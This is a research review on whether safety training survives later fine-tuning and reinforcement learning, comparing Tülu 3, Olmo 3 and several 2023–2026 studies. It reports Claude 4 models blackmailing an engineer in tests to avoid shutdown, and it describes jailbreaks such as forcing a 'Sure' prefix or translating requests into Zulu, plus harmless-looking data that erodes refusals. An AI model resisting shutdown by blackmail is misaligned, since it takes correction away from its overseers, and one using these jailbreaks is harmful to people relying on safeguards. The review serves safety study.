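The five models at the bottom of the table went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, skipping SFT and DPO, and differ in the kind of task they were rewarded for (*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, 2026). They show how reinforcement learning affects safety in a model that has had no earlier safety training.

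The effect depends heavily on the training task. On SORRY-Bench, training on instruction-following cut unsafe answers from 39.0% to 10.3%, while training on general prompts raised them to 55.7%. Training on mathematics, the usual example of a neutral task, left the rate of unsafe answers slightly below the base model's on SORRY-Bench and slightly above it on AILuminate.

These figures are hard to interpret because a base model that merely continues a prompt can avoid an unsafe label without refusing anything, and training on general prompts may have taught the model to answer requests, including harmful ones. The spread still matters to both sides of the argument, since a reinforcement learning stage can do far more harm than Tülu 3's did, and a stage that appears to preserve earlier safety may be adding some of that safety itself.

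#### The developers' own scores

Ettinger and colleagues measured the same Think models with a different safety suite and found the opposite trend. At 7B, the average safety score rose from 65.8 after SFT to 67.7 after DPO and 70.7 after reinforcement learning. At 32B, it rose from 64.8 to 65.3 to 68.8 across the same stages. In the longer version of the 32B run, which also had no KL penalty, the score rose to 83.6.

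Part of the disagreement may come from how the suites are scored. The Tülu 3 average, for example, gives credit for answering harmless requests, so it can rise even when the model refuses fewer harmful ones. This may not be enough to explain the difference. The jump to 83.6 is the hardest single result to reconcile with the pessimistic view, because it came from extending the kind of training that should have reduced safety if that view were right.

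The gap between Think and Instruct is also weaker evidence of erasure than it looks because some of the Think branch's higher unsafe rate may come from the reasoning it writes before each answer. The Qwen3 models can answer with or without writing out their reasoning first. Latif and colleagues found that turning reasoning on raised the unsafe rate with the same weights at all four sizes they tried, for example from 31.7% to 40.8% at 1.7B.

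### Harmless data that weakens refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two safety-trained chat models on ordinary instruction datasets. Training on one of them, Alpaca, raised the share of harmful instructions that drew a fully harmful response from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 7B Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both models are long obsolete, but the finding changed how people thought about fine-tuning, because until then the obvious danger was a user who deliberately trained on harmful examples.

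A likely reason is that nearly every example in such a dataset shows a request followed by an answer. Training for agent tasks has the same pattern, with actions in place of answers. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) found in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* that models fine-tuned to act as agents in web navigation and code generation became more likely to carry out harmful tasks and less likely to refuse them. This is arguably a worse failure than a harmful answer in a chat, because the agent itself acts on the request.

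#### Longer runs and different objectives

If training on harmless data weakens refusals, more of it should weaken them further. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested this with six training objectives in *Objective Matters*. In their main experiments, they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which already had safety training, on grade-school mathematics. They compared models trained on 25,000 to 800,000 tokens, then tried five jailbreaks on each. One adds an instruction to begin the reply with "Sure, I am happy to help!", and another translates the request into Zulu.

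At training budgets of 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, the objectives hardly differed. At 200,000 to 400,000, attacks succeeded more often, with the steepest rise for SFT and DPO. DPO's rate rose even though its training data contained an explicit safety signal, since the rejected responses included unsafe ones. ORPO, which adds an SFT term to a preference comparison and used the same kind of unsafe rejected responses, had the lowest attack success rate at large budgets.

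The evidence for differences between objectives is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. On the mathematics runs, the average success rate across all budgets and attacks was 6.8% for ORPO, 8.5% for SFT, 9.1% for DPO and 11.5% for SFT with a KL penalty. Vennemeyer and colleagues describe the penalty as limiting vulnerability, but SFT with the penalty has the highest average of all six objectives. The penalty's coefficient was only 0.001, which may have been too small to have an effect. On the other three datasets, every average lies between 10.8% and 12.4%, with a margin of error of nearly two points either way. Averaging over budgets can hide a rise at the largest budgets, but these averages do not support a firm ranking.

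The KL penalty did better when Vennemeyer and colleagues gave the models questionnaires designed to detect narcissistic, Machiavellian and psychopathic traits. Models trained with SFT scored higher on these traits at 400,000 tokens and above, while models trained with ORPO or the KL penalty showed no measurable change.

These curves shouldn't be extrapolated to a whole pipeline. Lambert and colleagues set Tülu 3's RLVR run at 100,000 responses. Even at 100 tokens each, that would be 10 million tokens, over ten times the largest budget here, yet the 8B model's safety score fell by only 1.7 points in that stage. Evidently, either reinforcement learning on a model's own responses erodes safety more slowly than imitating other people's text does, or the erosion levels off.

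#### Which examples do the damage

Research on individual training examples helps explain how later training can erase earlier safety. In *What Is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) looked for harmless examples that affect a model's weights in much the same way as harmful ones. According to a summary in *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning on just 100 of these examples raised attack success above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 examples chosen at random. A disproportionate number of the selected examples were lists, bullet points and mathematics questions.

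This is a serious point against the idea that training on mathematics leaves refusals alone because mathematics has nothing to do with them.

Reddy and colleagues extended the search to all 939,343 examples in their copy of Tülu 3's SFT data. For each example they computed a gradient, which describes how training on that example would change the model's weights. To limit the computation, they used only the last four blocks of the network and compressed each gradient to a short list of numbers. They then scored each example by how closely its gradient matched the gradients of known unsafe responses, and removed the top 20%.

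Training on the filtered data reduced the success of an automated jailbreak search by up to 22% compared with training on the full set, and largely preserved general ability. The filter also did better than asking a language model to pick out the dangerous examples. This makes sense if the harm comes from how an example changes the weights, which can't be seen in its text. The removed data included failed tool calls, arithmetic word problems and direct coding tasks.

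The finding supports the pessimists less than it first appears to. It confirms that harmless-looking data can weaken safety, but it also suggests that a minority of examples causes much of the harm. If so, developers could reduce the erosion by selecting data more carefully, and it would not be an unavoidable result of further training. The 22% figure is also a best case across several models, and it comes from changing the SFT data rather than adding a new stage to a finished safety-trained model.

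### Elasticity

The evidence so far concerns particular datasets and objectives, but Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, give a general reason to expect erosion from almost any later training. They find that further fine-tuning after alignment tends to pull a model back towards the behaviour it learned in pretraining, which they call elasticity. On their account, pretraining influences the model more strongly because it uses far more data. They compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, where the weakest spring, the alignment data, stretches most when the chain is pulled.

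They state the claim in terms of compression. A model that gives a text high probability can encode it in few bits, so a lower compression rate means a better fit. Let $\gamma_1$ be the model's normalised compression rate on the pretraining data $D_1$, and $\gamma_2$ its rate on the much smaller alignment data $D_2$. A still smaller dataset $D_3$ represents later fine-tuning. With $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$ and $k = |D_1|/|D_2|$, their theorem is

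$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(-k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means equal up to a constant factor. As the later data grows, $\gamma_2$ rises and $\gamma_1$ falls. The fit to the alignment data worsens about $k$ times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data improves. If the pretraining corpus is a thousand times larger than the alignment data, $k$ is 1,000, and a little fine-tuning does a great deal more to alignment than to anything learned in pretraining.

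Two sets of experiments support the idea. In one, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on successive slices of data and saved a copy after each slice. Later copies trained to imitate earlier ones reached a lower loss than earlier copies trained to imitate later ones, so returning to an earlier state was easier than moving to a later one. In the other, they trained models on varying amounts of safe responses and then on unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but lost that safety faster, and the decline slowed as they neared their pretrained behaviour. Safety initially fell faster in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

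The theorem assumes that the model was trained on all three datasets together, unlike in a staged pipeline, so it does not account for the order of the stages. It also accounts only for the amount of later data, not its content. The experiment with safe and unsafe responses has a related weakness. Its later data directly contradicted the earlier data, so it tested deliberate reversal rather than the effect of a stage such as mathematics training, which does not contradict the earlier data.

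Tülu 3 offers a rough check on the prediction about size. Its three models all started from Llama 3.1 base models, so elasticity predicts that the largest would lose the most safety. The losses instead shrank with size. From SFT to the final model, the 8B version lost 7.6 points of safety, the 70B version 6.1 and the 405B version 1.0. This isn't a clean refutation, because the training settings were not identical and the 405B model started from a lower score.

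The Olmo 3 results also count against the strong form of the claim. If a model drifts back to its pretrained behaviour, its unsafe rate should approach the base model's as stages accumulate. On AILuminate, the Instruct branch did move about a sixth of the way back towards the base model's rate after SFT. But SFT itself had moved it sharply away from that rate, and in the Think branch, reinforcement learning reversed most or all of the drift that DPO had caused. Elasticity may well exert a constant pull towards pretrained behaviour that a stage's own data can overcome. In that case, predicting whether a given stage will make a model less safe also requires knowing what the stage trains on and what it rewards.

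## The case that earlier safety survives

The figures that worry pessimists also show that much of the earlier safety remained. The finished Tülu 3 8B still refused nearly all of HarmBench's requests, and Olmo 3 Instruct kept most of the safety it had gained from SFT. Optimists consider this the normal outcome. They think a later stage changes the behaviour it rewards and leaves other behaviour roughly as it was, so safety persists unless the new data works against it.

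An experiment can support this view only if the model behaved safely before the later stage and that stage was strong enough that it could have removed the safe behavior. Both conditions are hard to meet.

### Safety first, then helpfulness

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained agents first for safety and then for helpfulness. Plaut tested them on ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which an agent uses tools that another language model simulates. A judge model scores the agent from 0 to 3 on safety and, separately, on helpfulness. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks for a larger dose of metformin for a patient without stating the dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed and entered 1,500 mg twice a day in the patient's record. Refusing isn't always safe, since one task is to send firefighters to a burning building.

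Plaut used four open models that already had their developers' safety training: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4. Plaut planned to test whether helpfulness training would erode their safety, but the models showed little safety to begin with. All four tended to act at the first opportunity, as Qwen did, and scored poorly. Plaut therefore gave them more safety training before the helpfulness training, using DPO on pairs of recorded attempts whose scores differed by at least 2 points. After this safety training, Qwen asked the user to confirm the new dose.

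Plaut then ran a second round of DPO on pairs chosen for helpfulness, with the safety-trained model as the anchor and the same beta as in the first round, either 0.05 or 0.1. Plaut also trained some models on helpfulness alone and others on helpfulness before safety. A different judge scored the models after training, on tasks they had not trained on, so that learning one judge's quirks would not raise their scores.

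Write $S$ for safety training, $H$ for helpfulness training, and $S,H$ for one followed by the other. Plaut defines the persistence of safety as

$$\text{Persist}(S) = \frac{\text{Safety}(S,H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)}$$

As with the measure $P$, 1 means that the whole effect persisted and 0 means that none did. The average was 0.84 at betas of both 0.05 and 0.1, and individual models ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. When helpfulness was trained first and safety second, the same measure averaged only 0.11 at a beta of 0.05 and 0.04 at 0.1.

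Here are the scores behind those ratios at a beta of 0.05, averaged over the four models and both judges:

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the developer's | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |

The 84% depends somewhat on how one measures it. Plaut's denominator compares safety training with helpfulness training, whereas $P$ compares it with the untrained model. Helpfulness training alone raised safety a little, so $P$ is lower, about 0.73. The judge matters more. With Qwen 3 32B as the final judge, the second stage removed none of the safety gain on average, while with GPT-5 mini it removed about 30%. The training data also differed between the two results, because each judge scored models trained on the other's ratings.

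#### Could the anchor explain it?

Plaut argues that the anchor can't explain why the helpfulness stage changed safety so little. The safety stage had its own anchor and beta, yet it moved safety by about 1.04 points, while the helpfulness stage moved it back by only 0.15. If the anchor were the reason for the small change, it should have limited the first stage too. It should also have preserved helpfulness when helpfulness was trained first, but it didn't.

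This is a good argument that the anchor is not the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that the anchor made no difference. Showing that would require running the helpfulness stage with a different anchor or with none.

Plaut also raises the possibility that the helpfulness training was simply ineffective, and doubts it without ruling it out. This possibility is hard to dismiss, because the table shows that training on helpfulness alone left helpfulness unchanged. Perhaps the original models had little room to improve, but the safety-trained ones had plenty, and the same training recovered only 0.14 of the 0.73 points they had lost. A shortage of data was not the cause, since the helpfulness sets were nearly as large as the safety sets.

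The two orders also gave similar scores, with 2.24 and 1.62 for safety then helpfulness and 2.13 and 1.58 for the reverse. The additive formula for anchored stages roughly predicts this if one stage is much stronger than the other, because the stronger stage dominates whether it comes first or last. On this reading, the high persistence of safety and the low persistence of helpfulness both result from safety training having the larger effect in this setup.

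It is also unclear whether the safety that persisted reflected good judgement. Across all the training configurations, larger gains in safety came with larger losses in helpfulness, and a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation. Training on both scores at once produced a result on the same line. Yet an agent can do well on both, for instance by using its tools to find a missing dose before acting. The trained models mostly became more reluctant to act. A developer who found them too reluctant would train them harder for helpfulness, and the experiment doesn't show how much of their safety would survive that.

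Plaut used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. This could have limited how much the second stage could undo, but it turned out to matter little. With four times the rank, which adds many more trainable weights, average persistence was 0.80 at the lower beta and 0.92 at the higher.

### Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code

Cho and colleagues, whose theorem relates a change in safety to the covariance between safety and reward, also ran experiments. They compared each of eight models with the model it was trained from. Six had been trained with RLVR and two with SFT on worked reasoning. They tested the models on 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections. One classifier scored each answer from 0 (safe) to 4 (most harmful), and another labelled it harmful or not.

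The average harmfulness score changed by −0.019 after RLVR (95% confidence interval −0.040 to 0.006) and rose by 0.828 after SFT. The share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by almost 25 points after SFT.

These averages combine models with very different histories. Pooling the five collections gives the following percentages of harmful answers:

| Starting model | Later training | Before | After |
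|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B base | RLVR, mathematics | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B base | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B base | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.5 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.8 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8 | 25.0 |
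| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8 | 44.1 |

Half of the RLVR runs started from base models, which had no safety post-training. These runs, like the Olmo 3 models trained by reinforcement learning alone, can show how such training affects safety but not whether earlier safety survives it. The average share of harmful answers fell only because of the two runs that started from the mathematics base model, the most harmful starting point. The share rose in the other four runs.

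For the three models that did have safety training, the rise averaged about two points. Much of that could be chance, and for the code model the two classifiers gave conflicting results: its harmfulness score fell from 1.36 to 1.15 even though slightly more of its answers were labelled harmful. But on the largest collection, 1,000 prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, the 32B model's share of harmful answers rose from 0.099 to 0.157. That increase is nearly four standard errors, too large to attribute to sampling, and the model's harmfulness score rose as well. The same run made the model measurably less safe while barely improving its competition mathematics.

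Still, the last three rows offer some support for the view that earlier safety survives. All three models share a starting model, and SFT raised the harmful share by 15 and 34 points, while RLVR raised it by 4. A difference that large is unlikely to result from which models were included in the average, but it might come from the data rather than the method. The SFT models learned from other models' long written-out reasoning, which can make answers less safe, as Latif and colleagues' test of Qwen3 showed.

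#### A penalty close to zero

Cho and colleagues conclude that RLVR with a KL penalty preserves safety, but the penalty in their runs was very weak. With their KL coefficients (beta) of 0.0001 and 0.001, a model that stopped refusing the phishing request in the earlier example would lose at most 0.0023 points, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Their mathematics prompts also included no such request.

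The 32B model had the stronger penalty but lost more safety than the 7B model trained on the same task. Since the two models also differ in size, this doesn't mean that the penalty did harm. But something else must have preserved most of the safety in these runs.

One possible reason earlier safety training survives reinforcement learning is that the model trains on its own responses. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviour the model already produces, so earlier safety training can act as a "safety buffer" by making harmful behaviour rare. The paper compared 7B chat models with their base versions under the same reinforcement learning and attributed the protection to safety training rather than model size. However, the design of the environment determined whether safety training helped or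 hurt.

### Safety learned before post-training

Influences from before SFT should be the most likely to be erased, because every stage of post-training follows them. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varying the text about AI in their training data. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The data for two more included synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems behaving either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

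All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO, using data from Olmo 3's recipe. Tice and colleagues tested them with multiple-choice questions that describe a dilemma facing an AI and offer one aligned and one misaligned action. In one example, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to its developers' goals or to the AI's own. The figures are percentages of misaligned choices. The last column is for models given the system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant."

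| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model | After SFT and DPO | With system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Mostly removed | 30.9 | 30.8 | 27.7 |
| Added: badly behaved AI | 50.8 | 26.9 | 20.9 |
| Added: well-behaved AI | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 |

With the system prompt, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The rates were 7% and 31% on questions from a textbook for which the team had generated no documents, so the difference wasn't just due to recall of the documents.

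The design includes all four models that $P$ requires. The added text lowered the base model's rate by 35.5 points, and a gap of 21.7 points remained after post-training, so persistence was 0.61. With the system prompt, persistence was 0.68.

#### What post-training took back

Post-training made the best model slightly worse, from 9.2% to 13.2% without a system prompt. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between their documents, which covered deception and power-seeking by AI systems, and the safety examples in SFT and DPO, which mostly covered users asking for something toxic or dangerous. Post-training therefore did little to reinforce what the documents had taught.

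The regression was much larger when the documents came late. In one variant, the team added them only in the final 1% of base training. The misaligned share fell to 0.9%, then rose to 15.2% after post-training, a persistence of 0.45. When the team added them only during midtraining, roughly the last tenth of base training, persistence was 0.28. The largest immediate effect was therefore not the most lasting. Early or repeated exposure may make the effect last better, but the model trained on the documents throughout also saw about ten times as many of them.

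The model that had read about badly behaved AI was the worst of the four before post-training, making misaligned choices 51% of the time. Afterwards it did better than the model that had read ordinary text, at 27% against 35%. The team suggests that a model that has seen a lot of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. That can't fully explain the result, because the same model's rate had already dropped sharply early in midtraining, while it was still reading about misaligned AI. The team could find no error in the setup to account for the drop. When they added such documents only late in base training, the expected effect appeared, and the finished models made misaligned choices about 45% of the time. With only one run of each kind, some of this may be noise.

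#### More training, harmless and otherwise

The team also continued training the finished models on 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions. That is about 900 times the largest budget in Vennemeyer and colleagues' experiments, in which jailbreaks became more successful as harmless training went on. But the share of misaligned answers stayed close to its level at the end of post-training, with no sign of the drift that elasticity predicts. The two studies measured different things, however, and a model can keep choosing the aligned option in a multiple-choice question while becoming easier to jailbreak.

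But fine-tuning on harmful data, whether bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, made all four models broadly misaligned, and the documents about well-behaved AI did not consistently prevent this.

None of these stages included reinforcement learning, and nothing in the regular post-training rewarded the misaligned choice. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) included some later training that conflicted with the earlier training. They invented a world in which an AI assigns ships to trade routes, and trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the most profitable choice agreed. In tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90%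 of the time. When the team replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones in which profit took priority over the charter, the figure fell to 13%.

Later examples shifted the model's choices in both directions. A model that had read about profit-seeking dispatchers chose profit 92% of the time, but only 46% after the same number of examples favouring the charter. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping a large volume of early text will outweigh a small amount of later evidence. But the test was harder than most post-training would be, because the conflicting examples concerned the exact decision the team later measured.

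In conversation, the model that now chose profit described and endorsed the charter about as often as the one that still followed it, so asking a model about its values would not have revealed the change. Conflicting examples were not always needed to weaken the charter's effect. With a different model, Gemma 4 26B, Baines and colleagues replaced the final SFT with reinforcement learning on tasks where charter and profit agreed. The charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points over a control after SFT, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning. The effect weakened only slightly when the model wrote out its reasoning first.

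### Two laboratories test their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI both published relevant experiments in 2026, on models much closer to those that people use.

Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. To fix this, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained base models on stories about admirable AI and on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how Claude should behave. After ordinary SFT, the blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents.

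Kutasov and colleagues then checked whether gains of this kind would last. They put four versions of a small model through reinforcement learning, one with generic SFT only and three that had first trained on constitution documents. Those three kept their advantage to the end, and they report that the earlier training and the reinforcement learning reinforced each other, which would be compounding in the terms used earlier.

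But the reinforcement learning in this experiment rewarded harmlessness. The team picked those environments because they were the most likely to reduce misalignment, so the later stage trained for the same thing as the earlier one. The report acknowledges this limit and does not claim that the documents would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. Complete pipelines provide some indirect evidence. Anthropic has used these methods in every production model starting with Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the blackmail tests and others like them, but many other parts of the training changed at the same time.

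In an OpenAI experiment reported in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning in which 5% of the data rewarded traits such as truthfulness, caution about risk and openness to correction. They then fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice. Its score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, fell by 0.31, almost as much as the 0.35 lost by a comparison model without the trait training. Outside medicine, its losses were much smaller than the comparison model's, at 0.08 versus 0.36 on a general test of misalignment and 0.07 versus 0.46 on a set of questions about alignment.

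The later stage taught the bad behaviour it was meant to teach, but that behaviour spread much less than in the comparison model. This is close to what optimists would predict, and the opposite of what Tice and colleagues found with similar fine-tuning on their much smaller models. The cause is uncertain because the comparison model had not been through reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a long run of reinforcement learning might entrench a model's existing behaviour whether or not any of the training rewards good traits. If so, it would presumably entrench bad behaviour too.

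## The case that it depends on the objectives and their order

The results so far do not fully support either the pessimists or the optimists. DPO weakened refusals in Tülu 3, but a longer run of reinforcement learning raised Olmo 3 Think's safety score by almost 15 points. The third camp explains such differences by what each stage rewards, arguing that a stage will preserve or strengthen earlier safety training if its rewards are compatible with that training and weaken it if they conflict.

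The name of a training method predicts little about its effect on safety. In the safety scores Ettinger and colleagues published for Olmo 3's 32B models, DPO barely changed the Think model's score but lowered the Instruct model's from 92.1 to 88.9. But those two runs used different data and starting models. A cleaner test keeps the method fixed and changes only the objectives.

### Four pairs of objectives, in both orders

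In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues ran such a test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They built two objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, from each of four preference datasets. They then trained on one objective after the other with DPO, in both orders. Each stage used the model it started from as its anchor, with a beta of 0.3. They trained LoRA adapters, which have about 1% as many weights as the full model.

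They scored every model on held-out pairs, comparing each with the original Llama model. The score, called the margin, is beta times the amount by which training has widened the gap between the log-probabilities of the better and the worse response. A margin of zero means the gap has not changed, and a negative margin means the model has shifted towards the worse response.

The first three columns of figures in the table track the margin on the first objective. The last column shows how that margin changed when the team trained the original model directly on the second objective.

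| Dataset and order | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | Change | Second objective alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmlessness, helpfulness | 0.93 | 0.71 | −0.22 | −0.36 |
| HH-RLHF: helpfulness, harmlessness | 0.73 | 0.23 | −0.50 | −0.51 |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, coherence | 4.05 | 3.78 | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, verbosity | 0.93 | 0.72 | −0.21 | −0.01 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmlessness, helpfulness | 14.07 | 16.93 | +2.86 | +1.32 |
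| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpfulness, harmlessness | 0.62 | 1.23 | +0.61 | +0.76 |
| UltraFeedback: instruction-following, honesty | 8.20 | 15.11 | +6.92 | +6.15 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, instruction-following | 5.33 | 13.11 | +7.78 | +7.47 |

In HH-RLHF, the helpfulness margin fell by 69% after harmlessness training, and the harmlessness margin fell by 24% when the order was reversed. In PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness rose from 14.1 to 16.9 after helpfulness training. Both UltraFeedback objectives improved. So training for "helpfulness" weakened harmlessness with HH-RLHF and strengthened it with PKU-SafeRLHF.

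Bhandari and colleagues attribute the PKU-SafeRLHF result to a strong safety signal, since many of the dataset's pairs set a refusal against a plainly unsafe answer. The last column suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the second stage, helpfulness training, also favoured harmlessness and so didn't erase it. Helpfulness training on this dataset raised the harmlessness margin even in a model with no extra safety training, probably because most of the responses marked as more helpful were also benign.

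The paper gives that last column too little attention. Its sign matches the change in stage 2 in all eight rows, and the sizes are mostly close. Harmlessness training on HH-RLHF lowered the helpfulness margin of the original model by 0.51 and that of the helpfulness-trained model by 0.50. The additive formula for anchored stages predicts this, because a later stage's contribution in that formula doesn't depend on what came before. The margin is the right quantity to compare because it is proportional to a change in log-odds.

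The persistence measure $P$ compares the full sequence with a model trained only on the second stage. For harmlessness followed by helpfulness on HH-RLHF, $P$ is (0.71 + 0.36)/0.93, or about 1.16. Across the eight rows, it lies between 0.75 and 1.16. The first stage's effect therefore largely persisted in every case, even where the margin had fallen by 69%. The margin fell because the second stage pushed the other way, so "forgetting" here doesn't mean that the first stage's effect was erased.

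Order mattered much less than the choice of objectives. On HH-RLHF, harmlessness ended at 0.71 and helpfulness at 0.28 when harmlessness came first, compared with 0.61 and 0.23 when it came second. In both safety datasets, the safety-first order finished slightly ahead on both objectives. These are single runs, so the small lead may be noise, but they don't support the idea that safety has to come last.

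The margins are a limited measure of safety because they are measured on fixed responses, so a model could improve its margin without refusing more often. Averages can also mislead. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the mean helpfulness margin doubled after harmlessness training, while the share of pairs with a positive margin fell from 67% to 57%. The UltraFeedback runs made 875 updates per stage, compared with about 281 for HH-RLHF, which may explain some of their larger gains.

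### Do the objectives pull against each other?

Where one objective did reduce the other's margin, the second stage may have directly reversed the first stage's changes to the weights. Bhandari and colleagues tested this by comparing the two objectives' gradients. An objective's gradient specifies how to change each weight to improve that objective fastest. The cosine between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. If the second stage were directly reversing the first, the cosine should be clearly negative.

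It averaged between −0.007 and +0.028 across the eight runs. The adapter weights also moved almost exactly at right angles to their position after stage 1. The team concluded that direct opposition is probably not the main cause, and suggested instead that the model drifts, that one signal outweighs the other, or that the absence of the old data harms the model. They call this evidence suggestive.

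The near-zero cosine doesn't rule out conflict between the objectives in HH-RLHF. The cosine was also near zero for UltraFeedback, at +0.004 and −0.001, although each of those objectives plainly helped the other. Since the cosine didn't reflect that strong agreement, it may not reflect conflict either.

The adapter result has a different problem. LoRA starts from random values, which with the usual settings would have a combined length of about 48.9 in this model before any training. After stage 1, the length was between 48.8 and 49.4 in every run. The direction the team attributed to the first stage therefore came almost entirely from the random starting values, and nearly any later update would have been at right angles to it.

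### Forgetting outside the laboratory pair

Two-stage DPO is a small, simple case. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) tested nearly 30 pairs of real models, each pair a model before and after some further training, on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They separately counted the questions that went from right to wrong (forgetting) and from wrong to right (gains) rather than comparing averages, because learning one fact doesn't make up for losing another.

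They also subtracted the effect of lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 80% on four-option questions before training and 70% after. If it guesses at random whenever it doesn't know, about 6.7% of its answers before training were right by luck. Luck alone would then change about 2% of all answers from right to wrong.

The amount of forgetting varied with the kind of training. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, where moderate means 10% to 20% of questions, with the largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. Reasoning training from a base model caused similar losses but larger gains. Reasoning training on a small dataset, starting from an instruction-tuned model, caused little forgetting and few gains. With large datasets, no single factor explained the results, but models trained on a broad mix of subjects generally forgot less than those trained only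 on code. Some of the code models' losses came from answering in the wrong format, such as giving a number when the question required a letter.

None of this looks like the catastrophic forgetting that earlier research led people to expect. But released models are not a random sample, since a developer who saw such forgetting would probably fix it before release.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACLArena*, show what can happen without that selection. They trained Qwen3 8B, starting from its base version, in four stages: competition mathematics, answering questions with a search engine, serving customers of an online shop, and following precise instructions. All four used reinforcement learning, and the search and shop stages began with SFT. The scores are percentages:

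| After stage | Mathematics | Search | Online shop | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| Mathematics | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| Search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| Online shop | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| Instructions | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

The search stage barely changed mathematics performance, while the shop stage erased nearly all the gains in both mathematics and search. Instruction training then restored more than half of the lost search score, although it involved no searching. The results in this table are hard to reconcile with any general rule that later training erases or preserves earlier gains.

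It also shows a limit of testing a stage in isolation. When Wang and colleagues trained the base model on the shop task alone, its search score rose from 13.3 to 19.3, but the same kind of training lowered the score from 45.2 to 14.6 when it was part of the sequence. Testing a stage on a model with almost no search skill can't show that the stage will destroy that skill. For the same reason, a developer checking whether a coding stage weakens refusals should try it on a model that already refuses reliably.

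The four reinforcement learning updates were nearly at right angles, with cosines of at most 0.004 in absolute value, but this evidently doesn't protect earlier skills. The SFT runs may have caused much of the loss, because they changed the weights three to seven times as much as reinforcement learning did. Wang and colleagues tried only one order of stages, but models they trained on just one task each also improved in some other areas and got worse in others, so the order can't be the sole cause.

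### A theorem about SFT and reinforcement learning

Niu and colleagues make a broader claim about order. They set out to prove that SFT and reinforcement learning can't be run as separate stages without the second undermining the first, because reinforcement learning after SFT raises the SFT loss and SFT after reinforcement learning lowers the reward.

Their first theorem assumes that both stages use the same distribution of prompts and that SFT fits its data perfectly, giving each response exactly the probability it has in the data. It also assumes that reinforcement learning, with the SFT model as anchor, reaches the exact optimum. Substituting the formula for that optimum into the SFT loss shows that the loss changes by

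$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\ln Z(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{data}}\left[r(x,y)\right]\right]$$

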